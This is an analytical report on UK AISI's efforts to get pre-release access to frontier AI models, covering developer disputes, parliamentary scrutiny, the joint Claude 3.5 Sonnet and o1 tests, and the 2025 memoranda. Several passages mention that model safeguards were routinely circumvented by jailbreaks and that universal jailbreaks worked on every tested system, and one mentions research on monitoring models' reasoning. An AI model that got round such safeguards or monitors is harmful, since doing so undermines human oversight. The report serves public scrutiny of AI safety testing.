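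Marc Warner, Faculty AI's chief executive, thought AISI risked taking on too much. In a Guardian interview that Faculty reproduced on its website, he said AISI had made a "really great start" but could end up red teaming everything, with a backlog of models it lacked the capacity to test. He wanted it to set standards that other governments and companies could test against. His company helped AISI test safeguards under contract, so it might well have gained if more organisations had to pay for testing. Still, his worry about capacity was reasonable, since AISI itself acknowledged that its capacity was limited. It tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

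Another question was which version of a model to test. Developers keep adjusting a model until its release and often afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that even small changes can affect a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features, so testers may learn little from one version about the version that customers get. It called this a "bait-and-switch" problem, although the problem can arise without intent to deceive. Testing the final version avoids the problem but leaves very little time before the launch.

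### How long

A company plans a launch around a date, reserving computing capacity, preparing customers and watching what its rivals are about to release. If AISI cannot say whether its tests will take five days or five weeks, the company has to either leave a wide margin or plan the launch without the tests. The companies were impatient for understandable commercial reasons, which also gave them a reason to prefer shorter tests.

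Outside testers had good reason to worry about time pressure. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been giving its safety evaluators days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless". The report came after February 2024 and concerned OpenAI's testing in general, but it suggests that testers were getting less time.

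AISI could not easily have promised how long a test would take, because that depends partly on the results. If a model does no better than its predecessor on a set of chemistry questions, the testers may have little more to do. If it does much better, they need to find out whether the improvement would help a real attacker, which takes experts and sometimes experiments with human volunteers. The search also has no natural end, because another week of trying different prompts and tools may uncover an ability that the testers had missed.

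Neither February publication gives a duration, but *Early lessons*, published eight months later, does so as part of a three-tier scheme that AISI was then piloting.

| Tier | When AISI would use it | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| 2, standard | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant jump in ability | Prompts and attacks designed for the model, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
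| 3, elevated | After a large jump or a worrying Tier 2 result | Full expert red teaming, possibly studies with human users | Several weeks |

If "several" means at least three weeks, a model that went through all the tiers one after another would need at least five weeks. The scheme gives a developer only a range to plan with, and the upper end depends on how dangerous the model looks. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its ideal end state. It also did not know how reliable the first tier was as a filter. If the automated tests miss a change, nobody runs the slower tests that would have found the problem.

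AISI's main method for saving time was preregistration, which means writing down a study's plan before doing it. Its staff would design the tests, choose how to score them and draft the report before they received the model, so that they could run the tests as soon as they had access. Only the parts that depended on the model, such as the final prompts, had to wait. In November 2024, AISI claimed that after thousands of hours of preparation it could run several testing exercises at once, "quickly and rigorously". In February it was still doing much of that preparation, so the companies may well have been right that it was slow. There is no public record of how long any of its tests took at that time, and only the companies' unnamed sources complained.

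Rushed testing can make a model seem safer than it is. In July 2026, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, from the regulatory news service MLex, reported a briefing in which AISI warned that tests using less computing risk underestimating what a model can do, which could distort decisions about releasing it. The briefing was about computing, but the same presumably applies to expert time. A company that asks for a faster test is to some extent asking for a less informative one, unless the tester can save the time through better preparation.

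*Early lessons* suggested another solution, which was to do most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one customers would get. It did not specify how similar the proxy had to be, or how testers would confirm that the results applied to the released model.

### What happens after a bad result

This was probably the most important of the three questions for developers. If a government body reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company's managers have to decide how to respond, and may later have to defend that decision to a court, an insurer or a newspaper. They would want to know beforehand which results AISI would treat as serious and who else would hear about them.

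According to its founding paper, AISI was not a regulator, and its evaluations were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for releasing a model. AISI would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The February paper repeated most of this, described AISI's work as a "secondary check", and added that AISI gave its feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

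These disclaimers protected both sides. If AISI had certified a model as safe, the developer could have cited the certificate in its advertising and after an accident. AISI also had scientific grounds for refusing to certify models as safe, since its tests could not rule out every danger. But the disclaimers meant that AISI might give a company alarming news about a model and then offer no opinion on whether to launch it.

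AISI could not order a delay, so it could hardly publish a rule saying that it could. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered this the central weakness of the voluntary system and drew a comparison with medicines, where a regulator can keep a drug off the market if the trials go badly. Proposals to give AISI legal powers came later, but the government had already hinted at them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published the day before the Financial Times story, raised the prospect of "future binding requirements" for developers.

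Several of the secondhand reports nevertheless say that the companies had agreed to change their models if AISI found flaws. MSPoweruser states this as fact, while Gale says they had agreed "potentially" to make changes. The Bletchley testing statement does not require them to. The matter seems to have been unsettled in November 2023, when AISI's founding paper said the department was "developing processes" for companies to respond to AISI's findings and act on the risks that governments identified. The same passage describes the June 2023 pledge to the Taskforce as one of "priority access", without the word "early". It also says the government would seek the same access for the new institute, so the department was not assuming that AISI had automatically inherited it.

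AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, later told a standards summit that developers submitted their models because they wanted someone to point out the problems, and that AISI still had no power to make them do so, MLex reported. That explanation is plausible for a flaw the company can easily fix, such as a jailbreak it can block in an afternoon. It is less reassuring if the problem is an ability the company intends to sell, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software, which defenders and attackers both want.

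AISI was less definite about who would learn of a bad result. The founding paper says it would share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, other governments and the public. In the February paper, AISI promised to publish only a selection, leaving out commercial secrets and anything sensitive for national security. It first gave the public details of its results in May 2024, according to Hogarth in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. *Early lessons* says that AISI staff used code names for the main companies and for each exercise, and that only people who needed the information could see it. These precautions would have reassured a company worried about leaks, but they didn't show which ministers or foreign officials would read the report.

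Early lessons describes how much work AISI still had to do in October 2024. AISI had begun but not finished defining capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger certain precautions, and deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It also needed to agree with others on what a developer should do once a model crossed a threshold, and it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security. More than eight months after the companies asked what would happen if AISI found a risk, it could tell them who made the decision but not what would count as a reason to delay.

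### An illustrative case

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model in six weeks. It spends the first two weeks finishing the version AISI will test and arranging access. AISI then needs four weeks to test it. In the final week, a few days before the launch, the testers find that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous microbe, which the developer's previous model could not do.

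Under the published rules, the developer decides whether to launch a model, and AISI has no power to stop it. AISI can pass on its finding, and according to the spokesperson's statement the government will expect "relevant action" before the model goes on sale.

The developer will first ask for the evidence. AISI may describe the problem but withhold the prompts that revealed it, since a company that has them could block those prompts without removing the model's underlying ability. Some of AISI's reasoning may also draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But without the prompts, the developer's engineers may be unable to reproduce the result or check their fix. In February 2024 there was no published rule on how much AISI should share. *Early lessons* acknowledges the difficulty and says AISI needs to work this out with companies.

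The developer may then argue that the result does not matter because a determined novice could find the same instructions online. That is a serious objection, and a human uplift study could test it. But such a study can take weeks, and neither side has promised to wait for the other. Without an agreed threshold, AISI also cannot show that the model has exceeded one.

If the developer accepts the finding and spends the weekend building a filter that blocks questions about the microbe, it has arguably taken relevant action. But nobody has had time to attack the filter, and AISI could do so only if the developer delayed the launch. The rules do not specify whether a developer should allow a second round of tests or who decides whether the repair is good enough. If the developer launches on time and AISI is still worried, AISI can tell ministers. It is unlikely to tell the public, because the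 finding is sensitive for commercial and security reasons.

If AISI had received the model on the first day, the same four weeks of testing would have produced the same warning with two weeks to spare. The developer could have used that time to build a better filter, and AISI could have rerun its quicker tests. But AISI would have been testing a less finished model, and the results might not have applied fully to the one on sale. The companies wanted AISI to speed up, but they decided when to hand over their models, and doing so earlier would have given both sides more time without shortening the tests.

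## April and May 2024: reports that access had fallen short

On 19 April 2024, ten weeks after the companies' questions about the tests became public, the news outlet Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let AISI test any unreleased model. Much of that spring's criticism of the companies relied on this article, *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal*.

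The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee repeated the story to Parliament the following month. It said that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to models they had not released. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on AI risks, wrote in its newsletter that the three companies had "all failed to share their models" before deployment and that the commitments Sunak announced seemed to have fallen through.

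For OpenAI and Meta, the committee's wording is closer to Politico's original report. Politico, citing four people close to the matter, wrote that both companies were about to release their next models and that neither had given AISI access. By that account, AISI's access was late and might never come. Of the three companies, only Anthropic had already released new models without a test, according to Politico.

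Those models were the Claude 3 family, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety considered Claude 3 the most powerful language model then available to the public, and reported that Anthropic had given AISI no time to test it before release. Unlike Meta, Anthropic had taken part in the June 2023 pledge, nine months earlier. AISI's private tests of Anthropic's models in 2023 might count as "priority access", but if the reports are right, AISI got no early access to Claude 3.

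The claim about Anthropic also has better support than the others, because Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke to Politico on the record. He said the company was working with AISI on how governments might test models before deployment. He is very unlikely to have described it that way if AISI had just tested Claude 3.

### Anthropic: "very difficult to implement"

The Center for AI Safety quotes Clark as explaining that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He had a point, since AISI had not publicly answered the companies' questions about timing and bad results, and the access contracts were still being negotiated in November. If the contracts had not been finished when Claude 3 was ready, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or hand over its most valuable product without agreed terms.

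The technical work should have been easier. By 2023, ARC Evals had tested Anthropic's systems before release, so Anthropic knew how to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. AISI had also tested Anthropic's models, presumably through an API, which can provide access to unreleased models too. The remaining obstacles were probably the terms and timing of access, which are hard to settle but depend largely on the company's willingness.

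Google DeepMind's test is also some evidence against Clark's explanation, because it shows that pre-deployment testing was possible in early 2024. But testing may still have been difficult, and a San Francisco company with no comparable base in Britain may not have been able to arrange it as quickly as DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Later events fit Clark's account fairly well. AISI tested Anthropic's next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June 2024, as TIME reported and Anthropic's launch documents confirmed. A company that had decided to deny AISI access would not have granted it three months later. But Anthropic had been discussing access since the previous spring, so it is fair to ask why it could not have finished the work by March.

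It is also unclear from Clark's remarks whether AISI ever asked to test Claude 3 before release. AISI had announced the start of pre-deployment testing only a month earlier and may not have been ready for another large model, though there is no public evidence that this was the reason. Blaming Anthropic alone assumes that AISI made a request and Anthropic refused it, and neither the committee nor the newsletter reports that.

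### Meta: one government at a time

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, gave Politico a different explanation. He said AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US institute. The Center for AI Safety attributed the argument to a Meta spokesperson and broadened it into a claim that Meta should only have to comply with American regulations, although Clegg's words left room for a secondary relationship with Britain.

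His complaint about duplication was reasonable as a forecast. If every government in the testing session at Bletchley Park set up an institute, and each institute wanted its own contract, its own version of the model and several weeks of testing, a company could spend months on this before every launch. Much of the work would be repetitive, since a model's knowledge of microbiology is the same in every country.

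In April 2024, however, few governments were asking for access. The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), a press release of 7 March, claimed that AISI had carried out the first evaluations of frontier models by any government. Meta was in effect declining the first request because others might follow. The companies had used the same argument the year before against sharing weights. It was stronger then, because sharing weights gives a government a copy that it could lose, and letting it test a hosted model does not.

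The British and American governments had also begun to deal with the problem Clegg described. On 1 April they signed a memorandum agreeing that their institutes would work together on tests, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also listed sharing "model access" among the things the two had agreed to do. In May, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in its fourth progress report that he wanted a network of institutes, partly to make it simpler for companies to work with several countries on testing.

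The Center for AI Safety cited the British-American co-operation against Meta, but it could also help Clegg's case. If the two institutes were going to share access, Meta could deal with its own government and let the Americans bring in the British. That defence depends on the US institute having been testing Meta's unreleased models, and there is no sign that it was. TIME reported that the US institute signed agreements for pre-deployment access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, four months after Clegg spoke. The one kind of joint test that the committee describes from the April memorandum was to use a "publicly accessible model", so it would not have given either government early access.

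Clegg had a stronger case about Meta's obligations to Britain. Meta was not part of the June 2023 pledge and could have acted in line with the Bletchley testing statement through the American institute alone, though it would still have had to give that institute its models.

Meta's case is unusual because it published the weights of its Llama models. AISI, like anyone else, could download them after release and examine them more thoroughly than a hosted model allows. But testing after release does the least good for such models, because Meta could not recall the copies if AISI found something dangerous.

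### OpenAI and the unnamed objections

Neither the committee nor the newsletter relays an explanation from OpenAI. The newsletter does report that other, unnamed people at the companies feared testing could leak intellectual property and slow down releases.

Hosted access protects a model's weights but not a company's other secrets. A rival would benefit from knowing when a new model will launch, or that it is much better at a certain kind of work. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, AISI had recruited technical staff with experience at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These hires made AISI better at testing but may also have worried their former employers' competitors. Confidentiality terms in contracts can deal with this risk.

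The concern about delay is harder to remove, because testing before release inherently involves some delay. If testers find a danger, the benefit depends on the developer being willing to wait and fix it. Clifford had predicted in November 2023 that commercial pressure would push companies to release early, and the unnamed sources seem to have been admitting that he was right.

### Did the evidence contradict Politico?

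The government had been announcing for months that AISI was testing models before release, which appears to contradict the reports that access had fallen short. AISI reported the start of such tests in February. The March press release described evaluations of frontier models "before and after release". Hogarth wrote in his 20 May progress report that AISI had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing.

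But Hogarth was more exact about the tests themselves, and referred to a single model. He wrote that AISI had run its tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", and added that the Chancellor had announced this in the Budget. The press release used the plural, but it covered models tested both before and after release. Read this way, the official statements agree with Politico's account that one company had given access. "Engagement" is also a loose word, since it covers a company that spends months negotiating a contract but never hands over a model.

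AISI's first public results, published the same day, also suggest that access had fallen short. AISI had tested five models in April, the month of Politico's story, and all five were already publicly available. It may have wanted a baseline for comparison with later models, so the choice does not prove that it had nothing newer to test.

techUK's February summary, which named Anthropic alongside Google DeepMind, points the other way, but its writer may simply have picked two well-known names from the list of companies at Bletchley. Clark's description of testing as something Anthropic and AISI were still working out is better evidence, because he was speaking for the company.

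A commenter on an online forum challenged Politico's article more directly, writing that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it "very wrong" and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. The commenter said these people could not give details because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is hearsay from unnamed people who worked for organisations that the story embarrassed.

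It may still be true. The comment is in the present tense, and AISI could have started work that spring on a model released later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an obvious candidate, since AISI must have received it before the June launch. In that case Politico would have been right about the models released up to April, and another company would have begun to share since then, as the private sources said.

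TIME's account, published in January 2025, mostly supports Politico's. It reported that AISI had tested at least three frontier models before their public launches: Google's Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The last two came out after Politico's story, so only Gemini Ultra could be the single test Hogarth described. Since TIME wrote "at least", there may have been other tests it did not discover. Some of the same people may also have spoken to both outlets, which would make the two accounts less independent than they look.

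TIME based its account of the Gemini Ultra test on three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said the test found no significant new risks. This is good evidence that AISI received early access from one company. It is weaker evidence of how the arrangement would have worked if AISI had found a serious new danger, because Google did not have to choose between its launch date and AISI's advice.

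TIME also described the test as not previously reported, which is only partly correct. The Financial Times had reportedly named Gemini Ultra in February 2024 among the models AISI was testing, though the testing may have come after the model's release. Politico then reported pre-release access to "Gemini", the name of a whole family of models, and the committee repeated this to Parliament. TIME was apparently the first to report the exact model, the timing and the outcome together.

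Politico's main claim was probably right for models released by April 2024. Hogarth's use of the singular, Clark's remarks and TIME's list all fit it, and only the hearsay and techUK's paraphrase conflict with it. Politico's account is less certain for models still in preparation, and it does not establish that any company had refused a request outright.

### Why outsiders could not check

On 17 April 2024, two days before Politico's story, science committee chair Greg Clark asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether AISI had had access to the new models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models when AISI requested it (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

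Donelan replied that AISI was the first body in the world to test models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not say which models, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". On changes, she said that where AISI found risks, "we expect relevant action to be taken", which was almost word for word what a government spokesperson had told the Financial Times in February. She did not say whether any developer had done so. Nor did she say how many unreleased models AISI had tested, and her answer would have been accurate even if it had tested only Gemini Ultra.

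Her reason was sound for the models Clark asked about. If a minister confirms that AISI is testing a company's next model, rivals learn that the model exists and that its launch is probably near. A company that expected such a disclosure would have another reason to deny AISI access.

That reason is much weaker once a model is on sale. Claude 3 had been on the market since March, so a minister could have said whether AISI tested it beforehand without revealing any company's plans. Perhaps Donelan wanted to avoid a precedent, since confirming some tests would lead to questions about why the government was silent on others. The government could have avoided that problem by publishing the same basic facts about every model a few weeks after launch. Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed AISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in their launch documents, so the companies did not always think a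 test had to stay secret.

AISI also had to stay on good terms with the companies, and naming one that had withheld a model might have made the next negotiation harder. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

If a developer launches a model and AISI makes no announcement, outsiders can't tell why. AISI may have tested the model and found nothing new, asked for access and been refused, failed to agree terms with the developer in time, or decided to use its limited staff time on another model.

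The government's silence was therefore poor evidence that companies had broken their word. The one early test that most accounts agree on was also secret, and the public learned which model it was from unnamed sources. But the secrecy also let ministers claim success without demonstrating it. Donelan told the same Commons session that the government would not rush to legislate, and promised to hold developers to account for the safety of their models. Parliament did not know which companies were taking part, so it could not judge whether the voluntary system was good enough to justify waiting.

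### The committee's report

The committee published its report on 28 May 2024, ahead of a general election, and addressed its conclusions to the next government. It praised AISI's staff and rapid growth. But it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, and said, "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the Institute's mission".

The caution was appropriate, because the committee's only source for the missing access was the Politico article, which it cited in a footnote. Its report therefore adds no evidence on this point, although a parliamentary report looks more authoritative than a news story based on unnamed people. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, an article for a security trade magazine, stated as fact that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models. Computer Weekly kept the committee's "If true".

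The committee was less careful about the promise itself. It wrote that a refusal of access would be "a contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park, although the published testing statement did not oblige any company to give access. The word "reported" suggests that its members knew it was hard to establish exactly what had been agreed.

A week before the report came out, 16 developers signed further voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, but these did not fill the gap in government access. The committee lists three outcomes the commitments were meant to achieve. The nearest to government access is that companies should be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments" about their approach to safety, which a company could do by publishing a policy.

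The committee wanted a factual account of AISI's work. It asked the government to identify the models and describe the tests. It also asked how the developers had responded, which Greg Clark had failed to find out in April. It sensibly distinguished between models that AISI had been unable to get and outright refusals, since a delayed contract is a different failure from a refusal. It wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused and give that developer's justification.

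### The government's reply

The Conservatives lost the election that summer, so a Labour government replied to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report. The committee published the reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, says the government responded to each of the committee's 62 recommendations. It also says AISI was continuing to work with several developers, but the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Another law firm, Wiggin, adds in its own *Governance of AI* that work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after deployment.

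The table sets these answers against the committee's requests.

| The committee's request | The government's answer, as the law firms summarise it |
|---|---|
| Which models AISI tested before deployment | No models named; AISI was working with "multiple AI developers" |
| What the testing involved | No description reported |
| A summary of the findings | No findings reported |
| Whether developers changed their models as a result | No answer reported |
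| Whether any developer declined to make a change | No answer reported |
| Which models AISI could not get access to, and why | No models or reasons reported; work on access agreements was continuing |
| The names of any developers that refused, and their justification | No names reported |

Both summaries cover the whole reply briefly, so they may have left something out. A third, A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also mentions no model and no refusal, and concentrates on the government's plans for legislation, including a statutory footing for AISI. Three sets of lawyers are unlikely to have overlooked a named refusal by one of the world's largest technology companies, since it would have been the most newsworthy item in the reply.

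Commercial sensitivity was an even weaker reason for withholding information in January 2025 than when Donelan cited it. Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were all on the market, and two of their developers had themselves disclosed AISI's tests. The government could reasonably have withheld the technical findings, which might help someone misuse a model. But it is hard to see how ministers would have harmed a company by confirming whether AISI tested Claude 3 before March 2024.

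The new ministers also had little reason to protect Sunak's reputation. If companies had plainly refused to honour his deal, Labour could have embarrassed him by saying so and used the refusal to argue for the binding rules it had promised. Its silence may mean that there was no clear refusal to report, or equally that Labour needed the companies' co-operation as much as the Conservatives had. The policy of silence was still in place in January 2026, when the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government did not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

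By Wiggin's account, the government was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers fourteen months after Clifford told the committee that the first three companies' agreements were still under negotiation. The summary does not name the developers, so they may have been companies outside the original three.

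## Tests, agreements and a new dispute, mid-2024 to the end of 2025

Ministers refused to name the models AISI tested, but developers began to name some of them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, three months after it had reportedly launched Claude 3 without a British test. According to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*, the company said it had given AISI the model before release, and that AISI had finished its tests and shared the results with the US institute.

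Anthropic wrote in its model card for the launch that AISI had tested a "near-final model". Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quoted that phrase the same day and suspected that AISI had received only "maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. He also noticed that Anthropic described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. If he was right, AISI's testers ran into the same refusals as customers.

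His inference depends mostly on what Anthropic left out of a short document, so it is weak evidence by itself. Four months later AISI wrote that its experience had shown testers need a version of the model without refusals. AISI could have learned this by testing without such a version, or by being given one and finding it useful.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The best public evidence of early access comes from two models that AISI tested alongside the US institute. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024. OpenAI released the second, the reasoning model o1, on 5 December.

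Both the testers and the developers confirmed the access to these models. The institutes published a summary and a technical report on each one. The summaries were *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. Anthropic confirmed the first test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI confirmed the second in its *o1 System Card* (2024), but it said the institutes had tested "a version of" o1, and it left their results out of the card.

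MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" on the upgraded Claude, so "joint" was a slightly generous description. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. Two teams with different tests are less likely to be misled by the same faulty one, but their scores cannot simply be added together. Biology was one of AISI's main reasons for testing models, yet the biology results came only from the American side, so the public did not learn what the British testers thought about that risk. AISI may have kept its results back for security reasons, or it may have had none to publish.

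AISI had described its methods that October in *Early lessons*. For cyberattacks, it often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a marker, the flag, in a computer system and the model passes if it finds it. A computer can check the result automatically. For open-ended questions, a second language model marks the answers against a list of points written by experts, and AISI compares these marks with those of human experts. The US institute also used a language model as a judge when it tested Claude's safeguards, and an appendix to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers how the institute developed the judge.

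These scores mean little on their own, so AISI regularly runs its tests on models that are already public and compares a new model's results with theirs, or with those of people doing the same task.

TIME reported that Claude was better than any other model the institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented" with jailbreaks.

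The second result seems like the kind of problem early testing should catch before release. Anthropic released the model anyway, and there is no public account of it changing anything in response. It is also unclear whether the institutes told Anthropic before the launch, since they published their findings four weeks later. Anthropic could reasonably argue that weak safeguards are tolerable on a model that cannot do much harm without them, and its scaling policy ties the strength of its precautions to a model's abilities. That argument holds only if the tests of those abilities are reliable.

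Other developers' models had the same weakness. In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). By then AISI had found universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also works with developers to find and fix such weaknesses, so some models have presumably changed as a result, but outsiders can seldom match a particular fix to a particular British test from the published cases.

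### Why AISI cannot declare a model safe

The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has a section on the limits of its results on the first page, before the methods. Two months earlier, AISI had written that the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

When a model fails to break into a test computer, testers learn only that it failed with their prompts and tools in the time they had. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out of a model nearly every capability that a determined attacker might.

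Each method also has gaps of its own:

- Automated question sets do not resemble the way people really use a model, so AISI warned against strong conclusions from them alone.
- Experts who probe a model by hand get a more realistic picture, but they cover fewer subjects and usually try each scenario only once.
- Models' performance varied greatly between different kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one says little about the rest.

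Tests can also overstate what a model can do if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. AISI therefore uses different tasks for adjusting prompts and for scoring.

More access would narrow some of these gaps but not remove them, because no list of tests covers every way of using a general-purpose model. AISI's position had not changed by October 2026, when its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it was not certifying models and did not say yes or no to any of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). A company's announcement that AISI tested its model is therefore evidence that AISI had access to the model, but not that AISI thought it safe.

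### The 2025 releases and the official totals

Developers published little safety documentation for some of the best-known releases of 2025, so there were few places where they could have recorded a British test. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, OpenAI declined to issue a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Nolan also described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as brief and short on detail. TIME reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool released that February, 22 days late.

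The table lists these alongside the releases for which the timing of AISI's access is known. It is not a complete list of AISI's tests, so AISI may have seen models that are missing from it. Nobody appears to have published how many days or weeks AISI had with any model in the table.

| Developer and model | Release | AISI access before release | What AISI tested | What was published | Changes attributed to AISI's test |
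|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes, to a near-final version | Dangerous help, using harmless stand-ins | Mention in the model card | None known |
| Anthropic, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes, alongside the US institute | Part of a joint test of biology, cyberattacks, software and safeguards | Summary and technical report in November; biology results from the US side only | None known |
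| OpenAI, o1 | December 2024 | Yes, to "a version of" the model, alongside the US institute | Dangerous help, using harmless stand-ins | Summary and technical report; no results in the system card | None known |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2025 | No UK test known | – | Safety report after 22 days | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 2025 | No UK test known | – | No safety report | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only afterwards, according to Google | Not stated | Model card after 22 days; AISI's role confirmed in August | None known |
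| Meta, Llama 4 | 2025 | No UK test known | – | Brief model card | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | No UK test known | – | No safety report by late August 2025 | – |

AISI tested many more models than these. It had tested 16 by November 2024. By 28 October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a written answer by the technology minister Kanishka Narayan. These totals do not show how often companies gave early access, because they combine tests before and after release.

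Of the first 16 models AISI tested, five were already public when it tested them in April 2024, according to its original account, or four according to a later one. Three others, Google's Gemini Ultra and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are known to have reached AISI before launch by November. For at least eight, public information doesn't show whether AISI had access before launch. This count assumes that AISI counts an upgraded model separately and that no model it tested before release was tested again in April.

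The totals also don't show how many qualifying models the leading developers released. Thirty would be an impressive number out of 35, but less impressive out of 100.

Tests after release do not show that a company kept a promise of early access, though it would not be a failure if they made up a large share of AISI's tests. AISI may, for instance, want to retest a model that has gained web search or a longer memory, or that outsiders have learned to connect to better tools. Narayan was asked to assess how making tests before release compulsory would affect public risk. He did not give an assessment, but replied that AISI tested models both before and after deployment, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. He could have given separate figures for the two kinds of test without revealing any company's plans.

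### Three memoranda of understanding

During 2025 the Labour government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies in the June 2023 pledge. The memorandums record what the government and each company intend to do, but by their own terms they are voluntary and "not legally binding". They were still an improvement on a sentence in a prime minister's speech, because the companies signed published texts.

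Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the first on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to improve how people find government information and services online. Its one passage on safety commits the two sides to "continue their research collaboration", through AISI, on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. The memorandum contains no promise of access to models.

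OpenAI's agreement followed on 21 July, signed by Kyle and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2025). The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. Work on security "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and setting up a programme to share technical information. That could be useful if OpenAI shared the results of its internal tests. But AISI would be getting its information about a model from the developer, while the original pledge was meant to let officials examine models themselves.

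Only Google promised to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It did so in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which the UK government published on 11 December. The agreement runs for 36 months. Demis Hassabis signed it with Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, although the legal party is Google LLC in California.

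"Priority" is the weaker half of Sunak's "early or priority access". The same memorandum also promises British scientists "priority access" to Google's latest AI tools for science, which seems to mean getting them before most other users. The two sides may have meant something more for AISI, since they added the word "technical". But they did not define it, and nothing in the text obliges Google to hand over a model before the public gets it.

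A separate research agreement, announced the same day, doesn't settle the matter either. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications, and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on AI's effects on the economy. AISI wrote that this would build on "existing work together on frontier model testing". Google DeepMind's account, Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), likewise presented it as an agreement about foundational research.

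The memoranda do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped giving access. Each text leaves any binding agreements between the parties unaffected, so the companies may have signed confidential contracts of the kind Matt Clifford described to MPs in 2023. Such contracts would matter far more than the memoranda, but the public has not seen any.

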